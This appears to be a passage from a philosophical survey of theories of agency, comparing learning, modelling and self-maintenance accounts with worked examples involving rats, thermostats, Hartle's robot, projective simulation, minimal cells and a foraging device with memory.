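Ludwig also objects that C acquires its function too late to explain why C makes the rat press. On Dretske's account, C acquires the function of indicating the light by coming to cause the press, so C already causes the press by the time it has the function. The earlier correlation between C and the light explains why C causes the press. One could reply that when we cite a belief, we are referring to that correlation. Ludwig asks why, in that case, we don't just cite the correlation.

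He also argues that beliefs are too flexible for Dretske's model. If you believe someone has insulted you, you might return the insult, plan your revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Having learned to respond to C with one movement doesn't explain why C later leads to a different one. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a related complaint, that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know what role the state's meaning plays on each occasion.

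Lockery and Stich question whether a state like C has a definite meaning. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and birds learn to avoid monarchs after eating a few. The birds also avoid viceroy butterflies, which lack the substance but look like monarchs. The internal state that makes a bird keep away could represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or both monarchs and viceroys.

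Dretske answers that the state represents whichever of the things it indicates explains why it came to control the behaviour. On this view, the bird's state represents foul-tasting monarchs, since the bird learned only from them. Lockery and Stich object that if food followed only some of the rat's presses in the light, the same reasoning would make C represent only the flashes that led to food. But the rat also presses at the other flashes and cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it seems more natural to say that C represents every flash. By that standard, however, the bird's state represents everything that triggers it, including viceroys, so the bird can never be mistaken and its state is a poor model of a belief.

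These problems are serious for Dretske's claim that the rat and the bird have beliefs, but much less serious for the claim about learning. Lockery and Stich accept that a complete description of the nerve cells would not explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them. The explanation also has to include what each bird has encountered. One could therefore require that an agent's own past explains its behaviour without requiring that thought governs it. Butlin's condition takes roughly this form, since it mentions learning and its sensitivity to results but not beliefs.

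## Agency as building and using a model of the environment

Butlin denies that the program with a complete map of a building is an agent, because it has learned nothing. The program has a stronger claim to agency on the modelling account, because part of its internal structure represents the corridors and it uses that structure to choose a route. On this account, it doesn't matter where the map came from, but the program has to use it. A data logger doesn't qualify because it only stores its readings.

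Barzegar and colleagues define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They argue that counting everything that interacts with something else as an agent would make the word add nothing to "interaction", but that requiring consciousness would be too strict. Their definition excludes complex systems that never interact with their surroundings and systems that interact but have no internal structure for organising what they take in.

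### Sorting as the simplest model

Barzegar and colleagues require at minimum a data model, which is much simpler than a map or a weather simulation. It is a set of elements or categories with relations between them, and a system can produce one just by sorting inputs into categories. Suppose a sensor reads 17.2, 21.4, 16.8 and 22.1. A logger just stores the four numbers, while a system that registers them as cold, warm, cold, warm has a data model with two categories. That system can no longer tell 17.2 from 16.8, but some loss of this kind is part of modelling, since not all data are useful or reliable.

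The system must also use the model. Barzegar and colleagues think a model represents something only because it is used. A stain on a wall and a lake may have exactly the same shape, but neither represents the other. If a walker uses the stain to find her way round the lake, the stain becomes a map of the lake.

Above this minimum, agents vary in sophistication. A simple heating controller might sort readings into cold and warm. At the next level, a system's models affect one another, as when the controller's model of the time of day changes which readings it treats as cold. A more complex system also draws on stored patterns of its past inputs and outputs, weights them differently, and acts on the one it selects. The most sophisticated systems can construct situations they have never met and work out what would happen in them. Such a controller could prepare for a power cut on a freezing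 night without having been through one.

### Snapshots and a schema

The physicist James Hartle (2005) designed an imaginary robot that shows how a system might build and use a model. He called it an information gathering and utilizing system, and used it in *The Physics of 'Now'* to try to explain why people divide time into past, present and future when the laws of physics do not.

The robot has a row of memory registers, P0 to Pn, each holding one image of its surroundings. At regular intervals, it erases the oldest image, in Pn, and moves each remaining image to the next register. It then puts a new image in P0.

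Two processes use these images. Process U turns them into a simplified model, which Hartle calls a schema. The schema keeps only what matters to the robot, such as where food and predators are and how they are moving. It can also contain built-in rules and regularities from long before the oldest image. Process C combines the schema with the newest image to predict what will happen and choose an action. C never reads the older images directly, so they affect the robot's behaviour only through the schema.

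Hartle points out that a frog trying to catch a fly needs the fly's present position and velocity, not its position ten seconds ago. But a single snapshot doesn't show velocity. Suppose a robot frog with four registers holds these images:

| Register | P3 (oldest) | P2 | P1 | P0 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the fly | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm |

U finds that the fly moves 2 cm per interval. C adds this to the newest position, and the frog strikes at 10 cm. The speed is a property of the series of images, and it can stay in the schema after the images are gone.

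A system can use its past without keeping a schema. Hartle also describes a "No Schema" robot, which decides directly from all its registers. It could catch the fly too, by working out the fly's speed afresh each time. Hartle doubts that evolution would favour this arrangement, because it devotes as much effort to old details as to new ones. Even so, the robot has to organise the images to find the speed, so it arguably builds a model for each decision and then discards it.

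Hartle saw no obstacle to building his robot, and *An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot* (2018) describes a laboratory version of it.

### Hopping between remembered clips

The invasion game that Räz used to argue for learning also illustrates another way of using memory. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) describes a program that runs through fragments of its memory, called clips, before it acts. One clip might be a remembered left arrow and another a remembered move to the left.

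When the attacker shows an arrow, the program activates the matching clip. Activity then hops from clip to clip until it reaches one that triggers a move. Each connection has a weight *h*, and the probability of hopping from clip *c* to clip *c′* is that connection's share of all the weights leading out of *c*:

p(c′ | c) = h(c, c′) / Σ h(c, x)

At first, the left arrow leads to "move left" and "move right" with a weight of 1 each, so the program is equally likely to choose either. If it moves left and blocks the attacker, the reward adds 1 to the weight of that connection, and the probability of moving left next time rises to 2/3. After eight such rewards, it is 9/10.

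The program can also forget. After each round, every weight changes as follows:

new h = h − γ(h − 1) + reward

The reward goes only to the connection the program has just used. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast weights drift back towards 1. If γ is 0.1, a weight cannot rise above 11 even with a reward in every round, so the program's chance of making the correct move never exceeds 11 in 12. But this forgetting helps if the arrows swap meanings. The program then has at least a 1 in 12 chance of making the new correct move, while one that has collected 100 rewards without forgetting has a 1 in 102 chance.

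So far, the program resembles the rat that learned to press a lever when a light was on, since both just strengthen connections between a stimulus and a response. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, Briegel (2011) thinks an important ability is still missing, that of going over an experience before acting. Memory lets a system relate its actions to its past, but he says the actions of simple animals such as the sea slug remain reflexes. Humans and other primates have this ability because they can recall something without moving.

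Briegel and De las Cuevas give their program a simple version of this ability. Each connection has a tag recording whether its last use brought a reward. If activity reaches a move without a good tag, the program can hold back, return to the arrow and try again. Once the correct move has a good tag, the chance of making it within *R* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^R

With p = 2/3, a second try raises the chance of success from 2/3 to 8/9. The program receives no new information between the tries, so the improvement comes only from better use of the information it already had.

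Clips can also lead to other remembered arrows. Suppose the program has learned what red arrows mean, and the attacker switches to blue ones. Without connections between the colours, the program has to start again from guessing. But suppose the blue left arrow has three connections of weight 1, one to each of the two moves and one to the red left arrow. A third of the time, activity goes straight to the correct move, and another third of the time it goes to the red arrow, which almost always leads to the correct move. The program therefore has about a 2/3 chance of success on the first blue arrow. If the connections between arrows become too strong, activity can bounce between red and blue until the attacker has got through the door.

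In another version of the game, the program can also move up and down, and the attacker starts to move diagonally, up and to the right. The program gets a small reward for moving either up or right, which strengthens both connections. When both weights pass a threshold, the program creates a new clip that combines the two moves, with a weight equal to their sum. If "up" and "right" have weights of 10, and "down" and "left" still have weights of 1, the diagonal move gets a weight of 20 and a probability of 20/42, or about 48%. The program may then move diagonally for the first time, which earns it a larger reward.

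The designers connected arrows of the same shape and specified which moves could combine, so the program exploits the similarity between red and blue arrows without having discovered that shape matters. It does learn over many rounds which moves succeed after which arrows. Its simulations are short-sighted because a tag records whether a move worked last time, not what situation it would lead to. Briegel and De las Cuevas expect other methods to be better at long-term planning.

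### What the data logger lacks

| Step | Hartle's robot | Projective simulation | Data logger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take something in | Captures an image | Detects an arrow | Measures the temperature |
| Keep it | In registers | In clips | In a file |
| Organise it | U builds a schema | Rewards change the connections between clips | Missing |
| Apply the result to new input | C combines the schema with the newest image | A new arrow sets off hops between clips | Missing |
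| Act | Moves | Moves to a door | Missing |

A larger file would not supply any of the missing steps. Suppose the logger is in a room that cools from 20 °C to 18 °C between ten and eleven every evening, when a caretaker opens a window. We could connect the logger to a heater that comes on whenever the newest reading is below 20 °C. The device would now act, but without using the file, so erasing all ten thousand readings would not change its behaviour.

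We could instead add a program that averages the readings for each hour of the day. The averages would show the evening drop, which no single reading shows. The logger would then have a model, but if the program only wrote the averages to a second file, the model would not affect the room.

The model has to affect the heater. At 9:50, the reading is 20 °C, so an ordinary thermostat leaves the heater off. A device that combines this reading with the averages can predict that the room will fall to 18 °C by 11:00 and turn the heater on early. This device performs all the steps in the table, and its old readings now affect what it does.

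If the device's averages cover only the last few weeks, successful heating will gradually remove the evening drop from them. The device will then no longer start heating early, and the room will get cold again. To avoid this, it needs a record of when its own heater was on.

Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, build this requirement into their definition of a "causal agent". Such an agent records both what its sensors detect and what its actuators do, and a learning component represents how the two are correlated. In their example, a device fires slow and fast particles at a small hill. The fast ones go over it and the slow ones come back:

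| Particle fired | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come back? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A logger attached only to the sensor would store yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, which looks random. A device that also records what it fired can learn that slow particles come back. If it gets a reward for each returning particle, it will start to fire mostly slow ones. It will also have learned something about the hill, which it cannot sense directly.

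### Traces left by the world and on the world

The physicist Carlo Rovelli describes the difference between recording and acting in terms of traces. His examples of traces in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) include a crater on the moon, a footprint in sand and a photograph, and he treats memory as a special case of a trace. In *Memory and entropy* (2020), he argues that separate systems at different temperatures can produce lasting traces if they take a long time to reach equilibrium.

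In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) describes agency as involving a trace that an agent leaves on the world, whereas memory is a trace that the world leaves on a system. His physical model of a choice is a warm body that occasionally passes heat to one of several cooler ones. With eight cooler bodies, each transfer selects one of eight possibilities and so produces three bits of information.

Rovelli's contrast describes the logger well. The room leaves thousands of traces on the logger, but the logger has no effect on the room's temperature. The motion-activated light does affect its surroundings, by lighting the porch, but it keeps no record of who came.

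But a system can have traces in both directions without being much of an agent. The sun warms a rock, and the rock later warms a hand. The two traces are even connected, because a sunnier afternoon means a warmer hand. The modelling account supplies the stricter criterion needed to exclude the rock, which passes the heat on without organising it. The controller with an error accumulator arguably meets this criterion, though only just. Its running total represents how much heat the weather requires, and the controller uses that total to set the heater.

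### How little modelling is enough?

The minimal version of the account seems to count the thermostat as an agent, because its rule sorts temperatures into two groups and it acts on the result. Barzegar and colleagues put simple reflexes at the lower end of their range of agency, which suggests that they would accept this. Miehling and colleagues, however, list the thermostat as having no model, because the information it needs about temperature is implicit in its design. So whether the thermostat and the motion-activated light have models depends on whether a system can have one just by being wired to treat some inputs alike.

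A stricter condition would exclude both devices. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes that roughly match the three forms of policy: reactive (Class I), with memory (Class II), and with a rule that changes (Class III). They say that, apart from noise, one can work out a system's input from its output only for Class I systems. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class isn't enough.

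They put on-off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on-off control. Class II seems right by their own criterion, because we can't tell from the heater being on whether the room is at 12 °C or 18 °C. The thermostat fails their condition in either class. There is a stronger case that Hartle's robot meets it, since changes in the robot's schema can make it respond differently to the same image.

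Barzegar and colleagues also say that an elementary particle cannot be an agent because it has no parts to organise information with. But they allow that an electron could in principle qualify, because it has both a position and a spin and might categorise its interactions by these two properties. They admit this is counterintuitive, and suggest either distinguishing more levels of agency or raising the minimum requirement for it.

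The electron would also have to use the result in later interactions, and it is unclear what "use" would mean here. Its spin affects how it moves through a magnetic field, but a rock's warmth also affects what happens when someone touches it. If that counts as use, almost everything uses its present state. One could instead require that the system can act wrongly because its model is wrong. The heating device that predicts a temperature drop at ten o'clock will overheat the room if the caretaker is on holiday and the drop doesn't happen. An electron can't make this kind of error because its spin doesn't predict anything.

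A spam filter can use Bayes' rule to decide which messages to move to another folder. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and the word "prize" appears in 40% of spam but only 1% of other messages. The probability that a message containing "prize" is spam is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.01), or about 98%. Barzegar and colleagues deny that calculating this makes the filter a Bayesian agent, because it has no degrees of belief corresponding to the probabilities. They leave open what more it would need. The filter still appears to be an agent in their minimal sense, since it uses stored word frequencies to sort new messages.

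Theorists of embodied cognition raise a more basic objection. They hold that agents get around the world through bodily skills, without consulting an internal copy of it. On this view, an agent is a model of the world rather than having one. Barzegar and colleagues reply that their account is neutral, because either a brain or a body can do the modelling if its activity varies with what happens outside. This allows for bodily skills, but varying with the surroundings cannot be enough, or the liquid in a thermometer would be a model of the weather. The skill must also distinguish between situations and guide what the body does next, as a cyclist's balance does when she leans into a bend.

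### Comparing possible actions

Another version of the account requires far more than sorting. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, similarly treats counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one acted in a certain way, as central.

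In Adlam and colleagues' example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet is worth −10. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. With an 80% chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

If the bus is worth 0, she should take it. If the forecast changes to a 30% chance of rain, the value of walking rises to 2, and she should walk. They suggest only that many decisions have roughly this form, not that people really do such sums.

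A thermostat never compares the results of heating and not heating, so it doesn't meet Adlam and colleagues' conditions for deliberation. They set thermostats aside because they are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate, which quantum theories of mind and free will also try to explain. They aren't trying to refute those who call thermostats agents, and someone could accept their conditions and still count the thermostat as a simpler kind of agent.

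| System | Does it sort its inputs and act on the result? | Does it use a model to compare actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, thermometer or data logger | No | No |
| Motion-activated light or on-off thermostat | Yes, if built-in categories count | No |
| Controller with an error accumulator | Arguably, through its running total | No |
| Thermostat that learns a household's habits | Yes | Not if it only copies past settings |
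| Bacterium | Yes, in a simple way | Probably not |
| Game-playing program with a frozen policy | Yes | Unclear |
| Rat | Yes | Plausibly, when it chooses a route |

The game-playing program is an unclear case because we can't tell from its good moves how it chose them. In principle, a system could choose well without a model by looking up each situation in a table of best actions. Adlam and colleagues answer that such a table is feasible only in simple environments. If a situation had just ten relevant features with ten possible values each, the table would need ten billion entries. It would also be of little help in a new kind of situation, because the system could only extrapolate from existing entries. They argue, partly from theorems linking wide-ranging success to modelling, that a system that copes with many complex situations must in effect contain a model, though they accept that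 looking up and modelling differ in degree.

Their conditions also rule out the electron. To compare walking with taking the bus, an agent needs two copies of the same model so that it can simulate a different action in each. A brain or an ordinary computer can easily make these copies, but under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A supply of identical states would remove the need for copying, but Adlam and colleagues prove that a purely quantum system still could not reliably carry out whichever action had done better in its simulations.

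## Agency as self-maintenance

On the self-maintenance account, an agent has to keep acting in order to go on existing, and its goals come from that need. A person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus would rather not get wet. A program could make the same calculation, but nothing would happen to the program if it got the answer wrong, so on this account only the person is an agent.

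In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a rough description that most definitions share: an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They turn this into three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity).

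### A cell that must keep its chemistry going

Simple cells are the clearest case. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, describes a minimal one with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. Molecules of M join to form a membrane around the reactions. Each cycle uses one A and makes two, so the cell can replace what it loses.

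This cell has individuality because the reactions make the membrane, the membrane holds the reactions together, and neither would last without the other. A desk, a pen and a lamp, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Their formal definition therefore counts a process as part of the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down on its own. The food supply is outside the system because it doesn't depend on the cell.

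Asymmetry separates what the cell does, such as pumping ions out, from what it undergoes, such as water seeping through its membrane. The source of the energy can't be used to draw this distinction, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Measuring whether the system or its environment has more influence on the other also fails, because a man who dives off a cliff moves in nearly the same way on the way down as a man who falls off it.

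The proposed solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations are symmetric between system and environment. The third breaks this symmetry because the system changes one of the conditions for some interval T. The diver does this when he jumps, and then he falls under gravity.

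Agency requires normativity because some movements start inside an individual without being actions. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but no norm of hers governs them. Conversely, an individual's need can be met through another's action, as when a cat warms her kitten by pulling it close on a cold night.

The minimal cell shows how a norm could arise without anyone choosing it. Each A molecule that completes the cycle becomes two, but some break down first. If 60 out of 100 complete it, they leave 120. If only 40 do, they leave 80, then 64 after the next round, and the chemistry eventually dies out. The reactions themselves therefore set a standard, which is that at least half the molecules must complete the cycle. The membrane must also let food in fast enough to feed the cycle but slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst. These standards differ from physical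 laws such as gravity because a cell can fail to meet them.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It rebuilds itself, it drives its own movement, and it needs the sugar to keep doing both.

Nothing on the list requires the bacterium to find what separate events have in common. A cell that is short of food needs food, whatever caused the shortage. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency takes time, since a response must come some time after the disturbance. Bacteria also compare the present with the last few seconds. But only more complex agents remember events. Honeybees, for example, may find their way back to the hive by restoring a sequence of remembered views. A reactive system that moves around can sometimes manage without internal memory even when the order of events matters, because its position can reflect what it encountered earlier.

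### Parts that make one another

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a related version that ties agency more closely to biology. They start from the parts of an organism that steer its chemistry, which they call constraints. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and a membrane controls which molecules pass through it, and neither is changed in the process. Constraints eventually wear out, so an organism has to keep replacing them, using other constraints. When each constraint depends on others for its production and helps produce others, the system has what they call organizational closure.

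On this version, a part's function is what it contributes to keeping the whole organization going, and agency consists of the functions that govern the organism's exchanges with its surroundings. Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that a system might produce itself and still die at the first change in its environment. Moreno and Mossio therefore distinguish minimal agents from adaptive ones, which can also alter their behaviour to cope with such changes. They hold that all living things are adaptive agents, which would include plants such as the scarlet gilia that Dretske excluded.

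Viruses do not maintain themselves. Outside a cell, a virus particle is a set of genes in a protein shell, sometimes with a membrane around it. It lasts, as a crystal does, because its parts stick together, and it does no work to stay that way. Some viruses inject their genes into bacteria, but they do this with energy stored when the particle was assembled inside an earlier host.

A virus multiplying inside a cell is harder to exclude. Its genes encode proteins that help to copy those same genes, which looks like a small loop of mutual production. But the loop relies on things the virus borrows from its host, including ribosomes, which build proteins and are constraints in Moreno and Mossio's sense. Multiplying this way often destroys the host. A bacterium also relies on things it doesn't make, such as sugar, but sugar is raw material, and the bacterium makes its own ribosomes.

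### The thermostat and the robot that recharges

Even before norms are considered, a thermostat fails the individuality condition, because its switch and sensor don't produce each other and would survive a year without power. Its setpoint matters to the householder, who gets cold, but not to the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make the same point about artifacts generally in *A Matter of Time*: a user or designer gives a hammer, a thermostat or an engine its function, whereas the parts of an organism have functions because they help to maintain the organism.

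A cleaning robot might drive to its dock whenever its charge falls below 20%. The battery powers the wheels, the wheels take the robot to the dock, and the dock recharges the battery. Each process depends on another and would run down without it. Read literally, the 2009 definition seems to include this loop.

Two remarks in *Defining Agency* count against the robot. The first is that systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside are not models of agency, and somebody else chose the robot's 20%. The second is that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts as an external constraint on the system and not as part of its self-regulation. But the rat's body temperature has an outside origin too, so the effects of failure seem more important. If the robot misses its dock, its motors, battery and program are all still there, and someone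 can carry it to the dock next week. A cell that starves for long enough falls apart, and food cannot restore it. The two would be more alike if the robot also had to make and fit its own replacement parts.

Some software depends on a supply in a similar way. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and must pay fees to persist. Suzuki proposes basing such a program's individuality on the cryptographic key that identifies it, and leaves open whether the need to pay fees could become a norm of the program's own. The key seems a weak basis for individuality. It identifies the program, as a name would, but the program's activity doesn't regenerate the key the way a cell's activity regenerates its membrane.

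| System | Do its own processes produce and maintain it? | Is it an active source of its interactions? | Are its norms its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, thermometer or data logger | No | No | No |
| Motion-activated light or any of the thermostats | No | In a weak sense | No |
| Virus particle | No | No | No |
| Robot that recharges itself | No, though it keeps its battery charged | Yes | Doubtful |
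| Game-playing program with a frozen policy | No | Partly, since it replies to moves | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chance duplicate of the trained rat would also be an agent from its first moment. It would need food as much as the original does, and that need doesn't depend on its history.

### Habits as things that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions, but not necessary. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, but they could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits.

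A habit persists because it is repeated, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Suppose a habit loses a tenth of its strength every day and gains one point with each use. Daily use holds it at about ten points, while a month without use leaves it with less than half a point. A habit can therefore have its own conditions for survival, which may conflict with the organism's. For example, each cigarette strengthens the habit of smoking while harming the smoker's health.

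A computer model applies the 2009 definition to behaviour of this kind. A simulated robot's sensors and motors are connected through a medium that changes with use, so doing something in a given situation makes the robot more likely to do it there again. Some patterns of movement lead back to the situations that trigger them, and so reinforce themselves. There is a reasonable case that some of these patterns are individuals in the sense the definition requires, and that they adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. If so, the agent in the simulation is the pattern of movement, not the robot.

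This suggests a better reason for excluding the cleaning robot. Its charging routine is stored in software and would be unchanged after a year of disuse, whereas a habit lasts only as long as something keeps repeating it. Habits of this kind also give memory another role in agency, since they consist of traces left by earlier behaviour.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) develop the idea into a theory of goals. They treat goals as attractors, which are states or patterns that a system tends to return to. Most theories that explain meaning by biological norms derive those norms from what evolution selected, but Barandiaran and Rama derive them from the individual's self-maintenance.

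### People with phones and people in groups

Another way to weaken the link between agency and life is to look at larger systems with living parts. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, considers a person using a smartphone to solve a problem. She argues that if the person and the phone continuously affect each other, they form a single system that sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. This system is an agent, although it isn't alive as a whole.

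She makes a similar case for groups, whose members create and enforce the norms they live by. John Mingers had objected that a cell makes its own parts, but a group doesn't make its members, who can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory avoids this objection because it takes the parts of a social system to be acts of communication, which produce further acts of communication. Mingers replied that Luhmann doesn't explain how these acts arise from the people involved.

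Tomczyk accepts that both kinds of system meet the conditions because of their living parts, so these systems are weak evidence that agency is possible without life. The person with the phone would still be an agent without it, and the phone supplies none of the norms. The simulated habits are a better test because nothing in them is alive.

Her discussion also shows that whether a system meets the conditions depends on where one draws its boundary. Fred Cummins pointed out that if we treat the cat and her kitten as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside it and all three conditions seem to be met. His point is an instance of a wider argument that such conditions depend on a frame of reference.

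### Flames, formulas and faults

López-Díaz and Gershenson object that persistence and recovery from disturbance are too permissive as criteria for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They direct this objection at a tradition from Ashby to the 2009 definition.

This is a good objection to Ashby but only partly fair to the later work, which requires more than stability. The flame is the most difficult of their examples. A candle's heat melts and vaporizes the wax, and the burning vapour supplies the heat, so these processes sustain one another much as the cell's reactions do. But the flame cannot change how it interacts with its surroundings when they threaten it, and it burns until the wax or the air runs out. Self-maintenance alone is therefore not enough for agency, and the account has to rely on adaptive regulation.

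For López-Díaz and Gershenson, a system that only preserves the conditions it needs is goal-directed but not yet an agent. It becomes an agent when its organization also lets it anticipate possible futures and adjust its interactions accordingly. This brings their view closer to the modelling account. A cell that pumped harder only after it had begun to swell might therefore be goal-directed without being an agent.

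Another criticism of the 2009 definition is that it is hard to formalize mathematically. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), McGregor made this criticism in 2016 and proposed interpreting systems from outside using the intentional stance. Barandiaran and colleagues had already conceded much of the criticism. They wrote that ideally one could feed in a model with unlabelled variables and identify the system, its norms and whether it is an agent, but they did not claim to be close to this.

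One difficulty is that an action can count as changing the conditions of an interaction or as taking part in it, depending on how the interaction is modelled. *Defining Agency* acknowledges that this is often the modeller's choice. In the heating equation used earlier, dT/dt = −0.1(T − O) + u, a thermostat changes *u*, while someone who opens a window changes the 0.1, which sets how strongly the outside affects the room. Opening the window therefore seems to change the conditions of the interaction, while the thermostat only takes part in it. But the modeller could equally rewrite the 0.1 as another variable, and then the person opening the window would be doing the same kind of thing as the thermostat.

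Ohmura and colleagues reply to McGregor that predicting what a system will do differs from finding the mechanism that makes it act, and that outside interpretations may vary with the observer. This is a fair defence of looking inside the system, but it doesn't supply the missing mathematics. To formalize how a system starts an action, they also set aside the question of how it determines its own boundary.

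Norms based on self-maintenance also raise a puzzle about failure. If a part works well when it helps to keep the system in existence, every part of an existing system might seem to be working well, and once the system is gone there is nothing left to judge. Barandiaran answers with the minimal cell. The other parts of the cell need B to react at a certain rate, and B functions properly when it does. B can therefore fail to do so while the cell still exists. In the earlier figures, if only 45 out of 100 A molecules get round the cycle, the number of A molecules falls to 90 and then 81, so the cell lasts for a while even though something in it is already going wrong.

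### A planner with nothing to lose

A program that plans deliveries across a city, finds new routes when roads close, and learns from its mistakes could qualify as an agent on every other account discussed so far. But it isn't an agent on the self-maintenance account, because it would behave the same way whether or not its survival depended on its success.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, defend this kind of verdict for language models. They argue that a language model lacks individuality because it is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. It lacks normativity because it does not generate its own goals. It only partly meets the asymmetry condition, because a prompt starts its activity. This last point is weaker for systems that break an instruction into steps and keep using tools long after the prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros grant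 that language models can carry out tasks with a purposeful structure, but they think good performance can't show what kind of thing a system is.

They seem right that nothing matters to the planner, but it doesn't follow that the planner does nothing. When it sends a van round a closed road, its goal explains the change of route, which didn't merely happen to it. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models lack "autonomous" agency, and this narrower term fits their argument better than "agency" alone. A system could then be an agent without being an autonomous one.

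The account has the opposite problem with agents that act against their own survival. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies, and a hunger striker refuses food. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that norms needn't serve the body, because a person also maintains habits and an identity, and a hunger strike may sustain these for as long as she lives. But if a lasting commitment can be one's own norm even when it threatens one's life, they need a reason to exclude the planner's commitment to its deliveries. A defender could say that the striker's resolve would fade if she did nothing to keep it up, whereas the planner's goal stays in its code whether or not the planner runs. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should make the striker an agent and not the planner.

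## Whether an agent needs memory, and of what kind

A hypothetical foraging device faces two doors every morning and opens one. Food lies behind only one of them, and a light shines red or green. In some habitats red means left and green means right, and in others the code is reversed. Both codes are equally common, and the device has no other information about which habitat it is in. In every habitat, the light indicates the correct door on 90% of mornings and the wrong one on the rest.

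Suppose the device has a fixed rule, such as "left on red, right on green". In half of all habitats the rule matches the code and the device finds food on 90% of days. In the other half it finds food only when the light misleads, which is on 10% of days:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Tossing a coin would work just as well. Adding a recorder that stores every colour, choice and result doesn't help, because the rule never uses the record.

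Now suppose the device keeps one bit of memory, which specifies its current rule, and reverses the rule after each failure. If today's rule is correct, the device succeeds with probability 0.9 and keeps it. If today's rule is wrong, the device fails with probability 0.9 and switches to the correct one. Either way, tomorrow's rule is correct with probability 0.9. From the second day on, the chance of finding food is therefore

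0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

In effect, the device adopts whichever code would have worked yesterday. It can do better by combining the results of several days. If the space behind one door is empty, the food was behind the other, so each day's result supports one of the codes. After three days, the code supported on most days is correct unless the light was wrong at least twice, so it is correct with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If *q* is the probability that the device has the correct code, it finds food with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*).

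| Past days used | Chance of having the correct code | Chance of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

No amount of memory raises the figure above 90%, because the light is wrong one day in ten. The device can keep a single count, adding one for each vote for one code and subtracting one for each vote for the other, so it doesn't need to store each day separately.

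The benefit of pooling past days depends on how often the light is wrong. If it were never wrong, one past day would be enough. If it were correct only 60% of the time, reversing after each failure would succeed 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while pooling would approach 60%.

Pooling all the votes can also be a mistake. Suppose the code swaps every 100 days. After the first 100 days the count stands at about 80, because about 90 votes have gone one way and 10 the other. The count then takes roughly another 100 days to fall back to zero. Until it does, the device follows the old code and usually goes without food, and by then the code is about to swap back. Over the long run this device does about as well as flipping a coin, even though its count includes every day so far. The one-bit device usually fails on the day of a swap and is back at 82% the next day. A count that gave old votes less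 weight would do better than either.

If every habitat used the same code, the device would not need memory, because natural selection or a designer could pool the results beforehand and build the code in. A device built with the code finds food on 90% of days from the start. One that starts without it and pools its own results loses about 0.6 of a meal in total before it catches up.

### Finding food and being an agent

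The figures show that memory helps a forager only when the code differs between habitats and stays the same for long enough to be worth learning. They don't show that memory makes the forager an agent. The fixed-rule device has the same wiring whether it succeeds on 90% of days or on 50%. If agency depended on this kind of success, moving the device to a different place could turn it into an agent.

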